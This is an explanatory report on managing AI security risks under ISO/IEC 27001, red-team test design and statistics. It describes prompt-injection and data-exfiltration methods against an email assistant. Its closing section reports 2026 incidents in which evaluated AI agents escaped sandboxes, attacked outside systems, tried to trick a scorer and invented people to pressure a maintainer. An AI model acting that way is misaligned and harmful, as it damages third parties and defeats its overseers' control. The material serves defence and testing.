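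Some other ratings in the OWASP AI Exchange are generous. It says control 8.2, on privileged access rights, fully covers the need to limit what a model can do, provided that whoever assigns the rights takes unwanted model behaviour into account. But an administrator could review every privileged account each quarter and never look at the assistant, because it may run under an ordinary account.

The ratings can also understate what the standards cover. The Exchange lists removing data that is no longer needed and masking sensitive training data as not yet covered by ISO/IEC standards, but the 2022 edition of Annex A has a control for each: information deletion (8.10) and data masking (8.11).

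Query limits are a clearer gap. An older page, OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Threats through use*, found no control for them in ISO 27002. Annex A covers capacity, but a limit set to prevent overload may be far too high to stop someone from experimenting on a model. Even a strict limit would not stop the extortion gang from practising on its own copy of the filter.

### Why a patch does not remove evasion or prompt injection

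Control 8.8, on technical vulnerabilities, requires an organisation to obtain information about vulnerabilities in its systems, evaluate its exposure and take appropriate measures. With ordinary software, this usually means patching. For example, a vendor announces a flaw in one version of a mail server and publishes a corrected version, the organisation installs it, and a scanner confirms that the old version is gone. Much of an AI system can be handled the same way, including the software libraries and the server that runs the model.

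Evasion doesn't. Suppose a researcher reports that the altered file *x* + δ gets past the filter *f*. The vendor adds the file to the training data and releases a new model *f*′, which labels it malicious. The vendor has now dealt with one file *x* and one change δ. A repair comparable to a patch would require

*f*′(*x* + δ) = "malicious" for every malicious *x* and every permitted δ.

No finite series of tests can confirm this, and for malware the permitted changes include anything that leaves the program working. The gang can start a new search as soon as *f*′ is on sale. Retraining is still worthwhile because it can defeat published tricks and make the next search harder. But a risk register that marks evasion as "closed" after the vendor's monthly update is wrong.

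A developer can't list every sentence that might redirect a model through prompt injection. The OWASP AI Exchange describes language models as "an unstable, undocumented interface with an unclear set of policies". Training a model to ignore injected instructions helps, but the Exchange treats this protection as probabilistic. It recommends setting fixed limits outside the model and assuming that some injections will succeed despite training and filtering.

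The "appropriate measures" in control 8.8 can fairly be read to include restricting a vulnerable system as well as patching it, but the routines that organisations build around the control depend on patches. Their tools match version numbers against a database of known flaws, a critical flaw has a deadline of perhaps 30 days, and the ticket closes once the update is installed. A ticket for prompt injection would stay overdue indefinitely because there would be no corrected version to install. The firm should instead record prompt injection as a permanent weakness, with the measures that contain it and a review date.

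### What replaces the patch

The most dependable measures limit what a manipulated model can do. To steal data through an assistant, an attacker needs three things, which the OWASP AI Exchange calls the "lethal trifecta", a term it links to the work of Simon Willison:

- text from the attacker reaches the model
- the model can reach sensitive data
- the system can send data to the attacker

Before any changes, the firm's assistant meets all three conditions, because it reads suppliers' emails, searches the archive and sends replies. If the firm removes any one of them, the theft fails even when the injection works. Reading outside emails is the assistant's purpose, so the firm can hardly prevent that and has to restrict the archive search or the sending instead. The Exchange recommends read-only mailbox access for an email summariser, which is a similar case.

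Removing the "send" function may not be enough. A manipulated model can put an image link in its summary, with stolen text in the web address. If the employee's mail program loads the image automatically, it sends the text to the attacker's server. The firm therefore also has to block remote images in the assistant's output. An ordinary link can leak text in the same way if the employee clicks it.

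These limits belong in the software around the model. A system prompt instruction not to send drawings is only text, so an injection may override it. A check in the mail server works regardless of the model's input.

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends tying each human approval to the exact action, so that the system rejects the message if the recipient changes afterwards. The reviewer also needs to see what the assistant proposes to do and whether it is reversible. An employee who sees only "Send reply?" is unlikely to notice an attached drawing.

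Monitoring and retesting help the firm deal with problems that its other controls miss. OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* recommends logging inputs, outputs and the model version, which helps an investigator reconstruct an incident. The firm can also run a fixed set of test files through the filter after each update. A sudden drop in accuracy may point to poisoning or a bad update, and in either case the firm can return to the previous version if it still has access to it. It can keep old copies of the filter on its own server, but it depends on the vendor for earlier versions of the hosted assistant. The tests are poor at detecting backdoors, because the attacker designs the trigger to be absent from normal test data.

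### When one defence weakens another

Adding controls does not always reduce total risk. According to Appel's review of the literature on the security and documentation of machine learning, countermeasures always cost money and often make a model more robust but less accurate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vendor retrains the filter against evasion. This cuts the gang's chance of success from 60 to 30 per cent but raises the share of ordinary malware that the filter misses from 2 to 3 per cent. If the firm receives 2,500 malicious attachments a year, the number that get through rises from 50 to 75. With the firm's earlier estimates for attempt and access, the expected number of successful evasion campaigns falls from 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03 a year to 0.015. The retraining reduces expected harm only if one such campaign does at least about 1,700 times as much harm as an average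 missed file.

Other defences reduce one threat but increase another. Federated learning keeps each party's training data separate, so a single break-in can't expose everything. But the OWASP AI Exchange warns that it makes a leak of some of the data more likely, and that any participant could poison the shared model. Similarly, a vendor that documents how its filter works helps customers assess it but also helps attackers evade it.

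Controls that work well alone can interfere with each other. If the firm adds approval steps for ten harmless actions, employees may start to approve everything by habit, including the one email that needs scrutiny. A safety check can also give an attacker a new target. Some assistants carry on without a check when it fails, for example by answering without filtering the documents they retrieved. The OWASP AI Exchange points out that an attacker can cause this failure on purpose. The firm can make the assistant stop when a check fails, but an attacker who can trigger failures can then put the assistant out of service.

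Most of this evidence is reasoning from how the controls work. Appel reports no measurements of her own, and neither she nor the Exchange estimates how often such conflicts occur or how large they are. ISO/IEC 27090 addresses them in clause 7, but ISO27001security's open account of the standard gives only the clause's title. Because such conflicts are possible, the firm should test the whole set of controls together and measure ordinary accuracy in the same test as resistance to attack.

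### Two sets of controls for AI

For its second comparison, the firm could look to NIST or to the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body for cloud security.

NIST already publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts a selection from this catalogue to one type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) describes overlays for five uses of AI:

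- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI systems

The predictive overlay would suit the mail filter, and the generative and single-agent overlays would suit the assistant. None of the five overlays is finished. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay in January 2026. In the outline, NIST still asked for comments on the structure and level of detail, and on which further controls to select (NIST, 2026). For developers, NIST (2025) planned to map SP 800-53 to its guidance on secure AI development only if resources allowed. The project's latest change, on 20 October 2026, was only a new name, and the project page lists no draft newer than the January outline.

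The CSA's AI Controls Matrix is further along. The first version, released in July 2025, has 243 control objectives (Cloud Security Alliance, *AI Controls Matrix v1*, 2025). Version 1.1 followed in mid-2026 and has 247 objectives in 18 domains. *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (Virtualization Review, 2026) describes the accompanying assessment and audit material as more important than the added objectives.

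According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), only 13 of the matrix's 247 objectives belong to the domain on model security. The matrix contains all of the CSA's existing matrix for cloud services, so a firm with an ISMS will already do much of what it requires. The AI-specific objectives are spread over several domains. They include one on prompt injection and one on storing model files safely, which matters because loading files in some formats can run hidden code. The matrix gives separate guidance for model providers, application providers, customers and other roles. This suits the engineering firm, which is a customer for both of its systems.

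Bregkou also reports that ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the matrix's 247 objectives, partly covers 97 and doesn't cover 5, while NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its companion on generative AI together leave 110 uncovered. These are the CSA's own ratings of overlap in subject matter, and they don't show whether a control works. The comparison also leaves out ISO/IEC 27001, which the firm's ISMS follows. Reavis (2025) announced references to ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 for version 1.0 in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping*, so the firm can start from those and check the changes by hand.

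For now, the matrix is more useful than the NIST overlays for a second comparison, because the overlays exist only in outline and would mainly attract organisations that already use SP 800-53. Whichever list the firm uses, it should treat it as it treats Annex A and include only the controls needed to address one of its risks.

### Who accepts the risk when the supplier holds the model

After treatment, a risk owner has to accept the remaining risk. The assistant's vendor can't be that owner because, although it can fix the model, it doesn't know what the drawings are worth and won't suffer most of the loss. The contract may promise compensation, but that covers only part of the cost and doesn't make the drawings secret again. The OWASP AI Exchange likewise says that a customer remains accountable for controls that only the supplier can carry out. It advises making those controls contractual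 requirements and checking the evidence that the supplier meets them.

The administrator who installed the assistant is a poor choice of owner too, unless that person also has the authority to restrict it or switch it off. The head of the design office would be better, provided the firm gives that role the same authority. The owner must be able to stop using the model, but doesn't need to be able to change it.

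The owner often has little information about the model. Appel describes a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models examined had a model card, the usual summary of what a model does and how its developers trained it. Fewer than 20 per cent of the cards had a completed section on risks and limitations. The common documentation standards don't cover security, so even a complete card may leave out security information the owner needs.

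The firm can ask the vendor for more information, though a small customer couldn't expect answers to all 320 questions in the CSA's supplier questionnaire. A few questions from the OWASP AI Exchange would already help, such as where the model runs, whether "private instance" refers to the model or only to the connection to it, what the vendor logs, and how long it keeps those logs. Even a clear answer has limits, since litigation in the United States required OpenAI to retain logs for a time, regardless of its normal retention period.

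If the vendor doesn't answer, the firm can accept the risk, add its own protection, or avoid the product. The Exchange also lists transferring the risk, for example through insurance, as a form of treatment. It wrongly includes transfer learning, which reuses a trained model for a new task and doesn't transfer risk.

For the assistant, the firm chooses its own controls, removing the assistant's ability to send and blocking remote images and links. It then reassesses each consequence separately. A drawing would now be lost only if an employee sent a manipulated draft without noticing the attachment. The assessors rate the likelihood of this as 1 or 2, and the consequence is 5, so the risk level is 5 or 10. The likelihood of a false summary is still 2 to 4, but its consequence is only 2, so the risk level is 4 to 8. Both ranges are below 12, so the owner can accept both risks even though the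 vendor has disclosed nothing new.

The register entry should state what the owner accepted, when the acceptance will be reviewed, and the assumptions behind it: the model version if the vendor reveals it, the functions that are switched off, and the questions the vendor left unanswered. If someone later lets the assistant send its own replies, the acceptance no longer applies, and the risk of losing a drawing returns to between 10 and 20.

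## Turning a threat model into security tests

The head of the design office accepted the email assistant's remaining risks on the assumption that a drawing can leave the firm only if an employee sends a manipulated draft. Nobody has tested that assumption yet. A security test would try to get a drawing out some other way, and its value depends on how closely the testers' conditions match those of the attacker in the firm's threat model.

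### Four kinds of test

A supplier may offer any of four kinds of test as proof that its product is secure. Testers vary different things in each kind, so the results support different conclusions.

| Test | What stays fixed | What the testers vary | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The system and the agreed boundaries | The way in, one weakness after another | These weaknesses exist and lead this far |
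| Red teaming | The attacker's goal | Anything the attacker might do, including tricks on staff | This route reaches the goal, or this team found none in the time it had |
| Robustness evaluation | The model and a set of inputs | The size or kind of change to each input | How fast errors increase as the change grows |
| Benchmark | The tasks and the attacks | The model or product | Which one did better on this set |

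For the firm's mail filter, a penetration tester would look for a way into or around it, such as an unprotected administration page. A red team would try to get ransomware to the archive, and might do so by telephone without touching the filter. A robustness evaluation would measure how many malicious files the model misses when the tester adds one, ten or a hundred kilobytes to each. A benchmark would compare several vendors' filters on the same files.

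AI researchers use "red teaming" more loosely, for anything from an afternoon of improvised prompts to an automated run that produces an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish red teaming as an "existence proof" from its use as a measurement. A team that tricks the assistant into revealing one drawing has proved that this can happen, but it has no rate to report if it improvised and didn't count its failed attempts. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* that even a properly counted rate may change from one session to the next, and they suggest averaging over several runs.

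Control 8.29 in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, "Security testing in development and acceptance", requires an organisation to define security testing processes and use them in the development life cycle. It doesn't prescribe a kind of test, so any of the four can count. The engineering firm develops neither of its AI systems, so only acceptance testing applies to it. A single acceptance test suits a product that doesn't change afterwards, but the filter's vendor replaces the model every month, so the result would soon be out of date. The firm should therefore link this control to control 5.22, which covers changes to suppliers' services.

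### From a threat to a test plan

The extortion gang that might attack the filter could also attack the assistant by hiding an instruction in an email. The table gives a test plan for that threat, using invented numbers.

| Decision | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Extortion gang that writes from a supplier's real mailbox |
| Tester's access | Can email a test account and practise on a purchased copy; sees no logs and no system prompt |
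| Target | The whole system: mailbox, search index, model, drafts folder, mail server |
| Attempts | 15 campaigns of 20 emails each |
| Success | A draft to an outside address contains a drawing, or the system contacts an outside server |
| Stopping rule | All 300 emails, whatever the results; an immediate halt if real data leaves |
| Record | Model, prompt and software versions, settings, permissions, dates, every email and its outcome |

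The test account should hold dummy drawings, and the firm should block the account's access to other organisations' systems, because an agent under test can reach systems outside the agreed scope of the test.

#### Access and target

Testers rarely have exactly the same access as an attacker, and the test report should state the difference. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants attacked AI agents by planting text in emails, files and web pages. Participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which a real attacker would have to find out first. Such knowledge saves testers time and makes their failure more reassuring, but their success doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same.

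The OWASP AI Exchange warns that conclusions about a model's security don't automatically apply to the application, search index and tools around it. If the firm tested only the vendor's model, by typing instructions into a chat window, it wouldn't learn whether the mail server blocks remote images. A test of the whole system, however, can hide weaknesses in the model. If the model obeys every hidden instruction but a single check in the mail server stops each attempt, the system passes and the firm doesn't learn that only that check prevented harm. The tester should therefore record separately whether the model obeyed and whether any harm followed.

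#### Success and stopping

In the competition, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. In most of the 41 scenarios, a language model also judged whether the agent's reply concealed the attack from the user. One scenario resembles the firm's case. A user asks an assistant for urgent emails, and hidden text in a marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise ordinary summary. A program can check just as easily whether a draft contains a drawing, but finding out whether an employee would notice it requires a separate test with people.

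The plan must also define what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition made 271,588 distinct attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for a verdict, and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was therefore 3.2 per cent of all attempts, or 12.8 per cent of those submitted. The firm should count every email, because the gang risks discovery with each one it sends.

A tester who stops at the first success can prove that an attack works but will usually overstate how often it works. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the tester divides one success by the number of attempts made, the reported rate will average about 4.7 per cent, because early successes produce very high figures. The firm wants a rate, so its tester completes all the planned attempts.

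Later readers often can't correct a flawed comparison unless the testers logged individual results, as Chouldechova and colleagues found when they tried to reanalyse other people's experiments.

### The ISO standards for testing AI

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), gives a procedure that such a plan can fit into. It applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of general software testing standards to AI systems. Unlike ISO/IEC 27090, it contains requirements as well as guidance. An organisation that follows it must test AI systems according to the processes in 29119-2, document the tests according to 29119-3, and determine a suitable treatment for each risk that testing can address.

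The processes in 29119-2 cover three levels: the organisation as a whole, the management of testing, and the tests themselves. During planning, the test manager identifies risks, ranks them by consequence and likelihood, and selects tests for the important ones. The firm can use its existing risk register for this instead of making a second list.

The factors that ISO/IEC suggests for estimating likelihood are the quality of the requirements, the capabilities of the staff, the complexity of the system and past experience. These help predict where developers have made mistakes, but not whether a gang will send a malicious email. The attacker's motive, resources and opportunity therefore have to be added from the ISMS.

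The specification also counts testing as a risk treatment. A security manager may find this odd, because sending 300 emails to the assistant doesn't make it safer until somebody acts on the result, for example by fixing a permission. The two views are compatible, since security testing is a control in Annex A, and an organisation that tests before release will keep some flaws out of the released system.

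For AI systems, ISO/IEC adds two levels to the usual sequence of unit, integration, system and acceptance tests. Data quality testing examines the data behind a model, and model testing examines the model by itself. Both normally come after unit tests and before integration tests, and each model in a system needs its own. The firm has to ask its vendors for these results and can start its own testing with the complete system.

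A separate part, 42119-7, is meant to give guidance on red teaming for all types of AI system, covering terms, risks and attack vectors, planning and execution, reporting, and the place of red teaming in the life cycle. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, in the Serbian standards body's catalogue, lists no stage after the project's registration on 15 April 2025. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page, assigns the work to a joint group of the committees for AI and for software engineering. The South Korean research institute ETRI proposed the standard and provides its editor, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, also unfinished, will build on Part 7 and cover the quality of text-generating systems. Until Part 7 appears,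 a firm that wants an ISO basis for red teaming has only the general process in Part 2 and would have to develop the guidance specific to attacks itself.

### What a number of attempts can show

Suppose all 300 emails fail. If each had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5 per cent:

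(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If the true rate were above 1 per cent, at least 95 out of 100 such tests would have produced a success. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper bound well when the number is large. With only 20 failed attempts, the exact bound is about 14 per cent, which gives little reassurance.

An upper bound of 1 per cent applies to one attempt, and attackers can try again. At 1 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

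1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The table shows how quickly small rates grow. The first and last rows use the lowest and highest success rates among the 13 models in the competition.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 20 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 8.5% | 83% | Over 99% |

Published success rates mix these two kinds of figure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one attack method scored 89 per cent and another 31 per cent. The researchers had counted a success for the first method if at least one of 392 responses was harmful, but had looked at only a single response for the second. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues also ran their own experiment on an older open model. They repeated plain, undisguised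 requests 50 times each, at a setting that made the responses very random, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialised method in a published comparison had reached 88 per cent on the same model, though with a different judge. A firm that reads "89 per cent" in a vendor's report should ask how many tries each success took.

The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, also makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

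TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true rate of 50 per cent. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each, but its errors differ, so one system appears to fail 60 per cent of the time and the other 46 per cent. For the firm's test, a judge that misses a fifth of real successes would raise the upper bound from 1 to about 1.25 per cent.

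#### Why independence fails

All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is rarely true of deliberate attacks. Testing 300 versions of the same trick gives little more information than testing one, as with similar files sent to the filter. A real attacker would drop the trick after a few failures and try something else, so the chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next.

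An average success rate can also hide a weak spot. Suppose the tester tries 100 different tricks once each and one succeeds, giving a measured rate of 1 per cent. Every trick might work 1 per cent of the time, or one might always work and the other 99 never. In the second case, an attacker who finds the trick that works can succeed every time.

In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the overall success rate stayed roughly constant. Individual participants could still have improved a great deal, because the totals combine attempts by many people of very different skill who moved freely between models and scenarios.

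The firm can reduce the problem by counting campaigns instead of individual emails. If none of the 15 campaigns succeeds, the upper bound for a campaign of 20 emails is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18 per cent, the same as in the table. This calculation requires the campaigns to be independent of one another, but not the emails within each campaign. Different people should therefore run the campaigns, or at least start from different ideas. To bring the bound below 10 per cent, the firm would need 29 campaigns without a success, or 580 emails.

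### Whether a passed test shows that the risk is treated

The risk owner can conclude from a clean test result that the controls work and the risk is treated, but only if the tests covered the attacks in the threat model, the testers were at least as capable as the attacker, and the firm still uses the system they tested.

#### Coverage

If the assistant reads both emails and project files, a test that uses only emails doesn't show whether it can resist a malicious document from a supplier. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against AI agents, argues that an evaluation can also overstate robustness if it leaves out a whole attack technique, however cleverly the tester adapts the others.

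Test cases can also miss the threat. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten "harmful" requests on political activities from a published test set and found that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. The attack success rate on that set therefore shows little about how dangerous or safe a system is. The firm's test cases have to involve its own drawings, suppliers and permissions, which a general set of injection prompts can't include.

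No test covers everything, and the risk owner doesn't need complete coverage to accept a risk. The tester can mark each important attack route in the threat model as tested, partly tested or untested, so the owner can see which part of the risk acceptance still depends on judgement.

#### Tester strength

For attacks on language models, the premise about the tester's ability has been the least reliable. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Two of the defences let through as little as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks in a benchmark but more than 95 per cent of the adaptive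 ones. In a competition with over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

The original developers tested their defences against a list of known attacks, and the defences stopped them. That result may be correct, but it is a mistake to assume it also applies to attackers who can see that the listed attacks no longer work.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing resources and did not study how hard each defence was to break. They also caution against comparing the figures between defences. Their work refutes the claim that these defences are robust, but it doesn't show that a particular gang would get past them. The engineering firm's profile limits the attacker to one skilled person and two weeks. A tester working within those limits can fairly judge whether that attacker would succeed, provided the report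 states the limits and nobody shortens the result to "secure against prompt injection".

The same attacker can do more each year as models improve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested defending models against a series of increasingly capable attacker models, up to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and found that the defenders' measured resistance fell as the attackers improved. The paper also compares an adaptive attack with a ready-made one on 80 scenarios. The adaptive attack succeeded in six and the ready-made one in two, a difference small enough to be chance. The trend across attacker models matters more to the firm, because anyone who can rent a stronger model can attack more effectively.

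Defences outside the model have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports testing nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. It found that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in the application code, which checked each response before the user received it, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Dividing 3 by 15,000 gives an upper bound of 0.02 per cent on the leak rate per attack, but these attempts were even less independent than the firm's emails. The filter's task was probably also easier than the firm's would be, since it had to block only a few embedded secrets, whereas a drawing can leak through a description in different words. Still, the result supports the firm's choice to rely on blocked sending and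 blocked links rather than on the model to behave safely.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because participants knew more than real attackers would. This reasoning holds for knowledge but not for skill, because the figures are averages over all participants, and a small number of skilled ones had a disproportionate influence on the results. An expert could well exceed the 0.5 per cent measured for the most resistant model.

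#### An unchanged system

Either vendor can replace its model after the test. ISO/IEC calls it "essential" to repeat the original model tests periodically if an organisation wants consistent performance in operation.

Smaller changes can matter too. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings that control how random a model's answers are, the success rate of a single request stayed near 20 per cent for most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose clearly with the randomness. A vendor that increases the randomness to make the assistant's drafts livelier could therefore help an attacker who keeps trying, even if the model itself stays the same. A test that tries each case only once would not reveal this.

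These objections weaken a passed test more than a failed one. If one email makes the assistant put a drawing in a draft, that version of the system had the weakness, regardless of the tests' coverage or the testers' skill. A pass supports only a narrower statement, such as "15 campaigns by testers with this access and two weeks of preparation produced no success against this version".

### When to test again

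Red teaming can't be a one-time exercise, and Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating it especially after structural changes. Not every change justifies another 300 emails, so the firm can match the effort to the event:

- *The vendor updates the filter or the assistant's model.* The firm reruns a fixed set of earlier attacks and some ordinary work. If a result changes, it runs new campaigns.
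- *The firm changes the system prompt, permissions, tools or data sources.* It tests every route that the change affects, on the whole system. Giving the assistant the ability to send replies calls for the full plan again.
- *A new attack tool or a much more capable model becomes available.* The firm runs new campaigns even though its own system is the same as before.
- *The attacker's motive or access changes*, as when the insurer began to pay for certain diagnoses. The firm revises the profile first and then the test.
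- *An incident or near miss occurs.* The firm reproduces it and adds it to the fixed set.
- *Six months pass without any known change.* The firm reruns the fixed set anyway, because the vendor may not have announced an update.

The fixed set takes few resources to run and is useful for detecting when something has become worse. It can't show that the assistant resists new attacks, for the same reason that the developers' lists failed in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Dziemian and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about their own benchmark and plan to refresh it with a new competition every quarter.

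### Returning the result to the risk register

A test result helps estimate the probability of one step in the chain from attempt to harm. Suppose 6 of the 15 campaigns produce a draft containing a drawing, and in a separate exercise 3 of 30 employees send such a draft without noticing. The best estimates for the two steps are 40 and 10 per cent, so about 4 per cent of campaigns would leak a drawing, if each successful campaign produces one such draft. If the assessors expect a campaign in one year out of five, the estimated chance of a leak is 0.8 per cent a year, or about once in 125 years, which is a likelihood score of 1.

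Both samples are small, so the 95 per cent ranges are wide, at roughly 16 to 68 per cent for the campaigns and 2 to 27 per cent for the employees. If both rates were at the upper ends of their ranges, the firm would lose a drawing about once in 28 years, which is a likelihood of 2. The owner had accepted a likelihood of 1 or 2, so the acceptance can stand, although the model failed in 6 of 15 campaigns. At those upper ends, the likelihood would reach 3, and the risk level 15, only if a campaign occurred in more than about 55 per cent of years. As with the filter, better information about how often attacks occur would help more than another hundred test emails.

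In the register entry, the firm records the test conditions, the untested routes and the event that will trigger the next test. If a tester reached a drawing by a route that nobody had listed, such as an attachment preview that loads outside content, that route becomes a new scenario with its own rating. If a control that the statement of applicability describes as in place didn't work, the firm also has to correct that statement and reassess the risk as if the control were absent until someone repairs it.

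## When the tested AI system becomes the source of the threat

In the test plan for the engineering firm's email assistant, a tester plays the attacker and the assistant is the target. In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that AI agents they were testing had attacked outside systems or people that nobody had told them to attack. Conventional threat models place the attacker outside the organisation or among its staff and suppliers. An agent under test is none of these, yet it works inside the test environment with access the testers gave it.

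### The incidents of 2026

All the incidents happened during cyber evaluations, in which testers measure how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. The agent usually has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Testers often switch off the safeguards included in customers' versions to see what the model can do without them.

OpenAI intended its evaluation environment to have no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained production credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in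 on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those joined the attack. These figures are estimates, because the reviewers had some 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

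OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents. No model has ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these make up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, whereas METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. The difference affects the choice of controls, because removing published answers from the internet would do little to stop an agent that is looking for information about the scorer.

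Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in all. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the supplier of the test environment, meant that they did.

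In four of the six runs, a model attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the last run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

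The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

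AISI names persistent agents, difficult tasks, open internet access and a lack of live monitoring as causes. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from real people, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules.

Apart from METR's review, these accounts come from the organisations that ran the tests. The July breach is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because the victim announced it five days before OpenAI did, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected one. The stated causes deserve more caution, since each organisation was judging its own mistakes.

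### Failures that known controls cover

The table compares the usual purpose of the relevant Annex A controls with what went wrong.

| Control | Usual purpose | In the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of environments (8.31) | Keep development and testing from harming production | OpenAI's isolated workloads shared a service; Irregular's environment was online by mistake, AISI's by choice |
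| Test information (8.33) | Choose suitable test data and protect any real data in it | A fictional company had a real company's name; some tasks were impossible or looked impossible |
| Protection during audit testing (8.34) | Agree tests of operational systems with the responsible managers | The agents reached operational systems whose owners had agreed to nothing |
| Supplier management (5.19 to 5.22) | Set and check security requirements for suppliers | Anthropic and Irregular had different understandings of internet access |

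An ordinary review should have caught the Anthropic failure, since trying to open an outside web page from the test machine before the first run would have exposed it. The contract could have stated who would do this check. Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

AISI's main failure was relying on an outdated risk acceptance. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a new risk assessment when significant changes occur, and a much more capable model is surely a significant change.

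OpenAI had several chances to intervene, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made the centre of its coverage:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop.
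- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator rights over the package service. OpenAI blocked that route and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Many of the workloads also shared one credential for the package service, which a routine access review should have flagged. Clause 10 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to remove the cause of a failure. OpenAI closed the technical flaw, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

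### Failures without a category

Responders normally expect an alert like the one on 27 June to come from either an intruder or an approved test. This one came from an approved test that behaved like an intruder. Tracing it to the evaluation should have worried them, but may have reassured them instead. OpenAI now acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety and security incidents.

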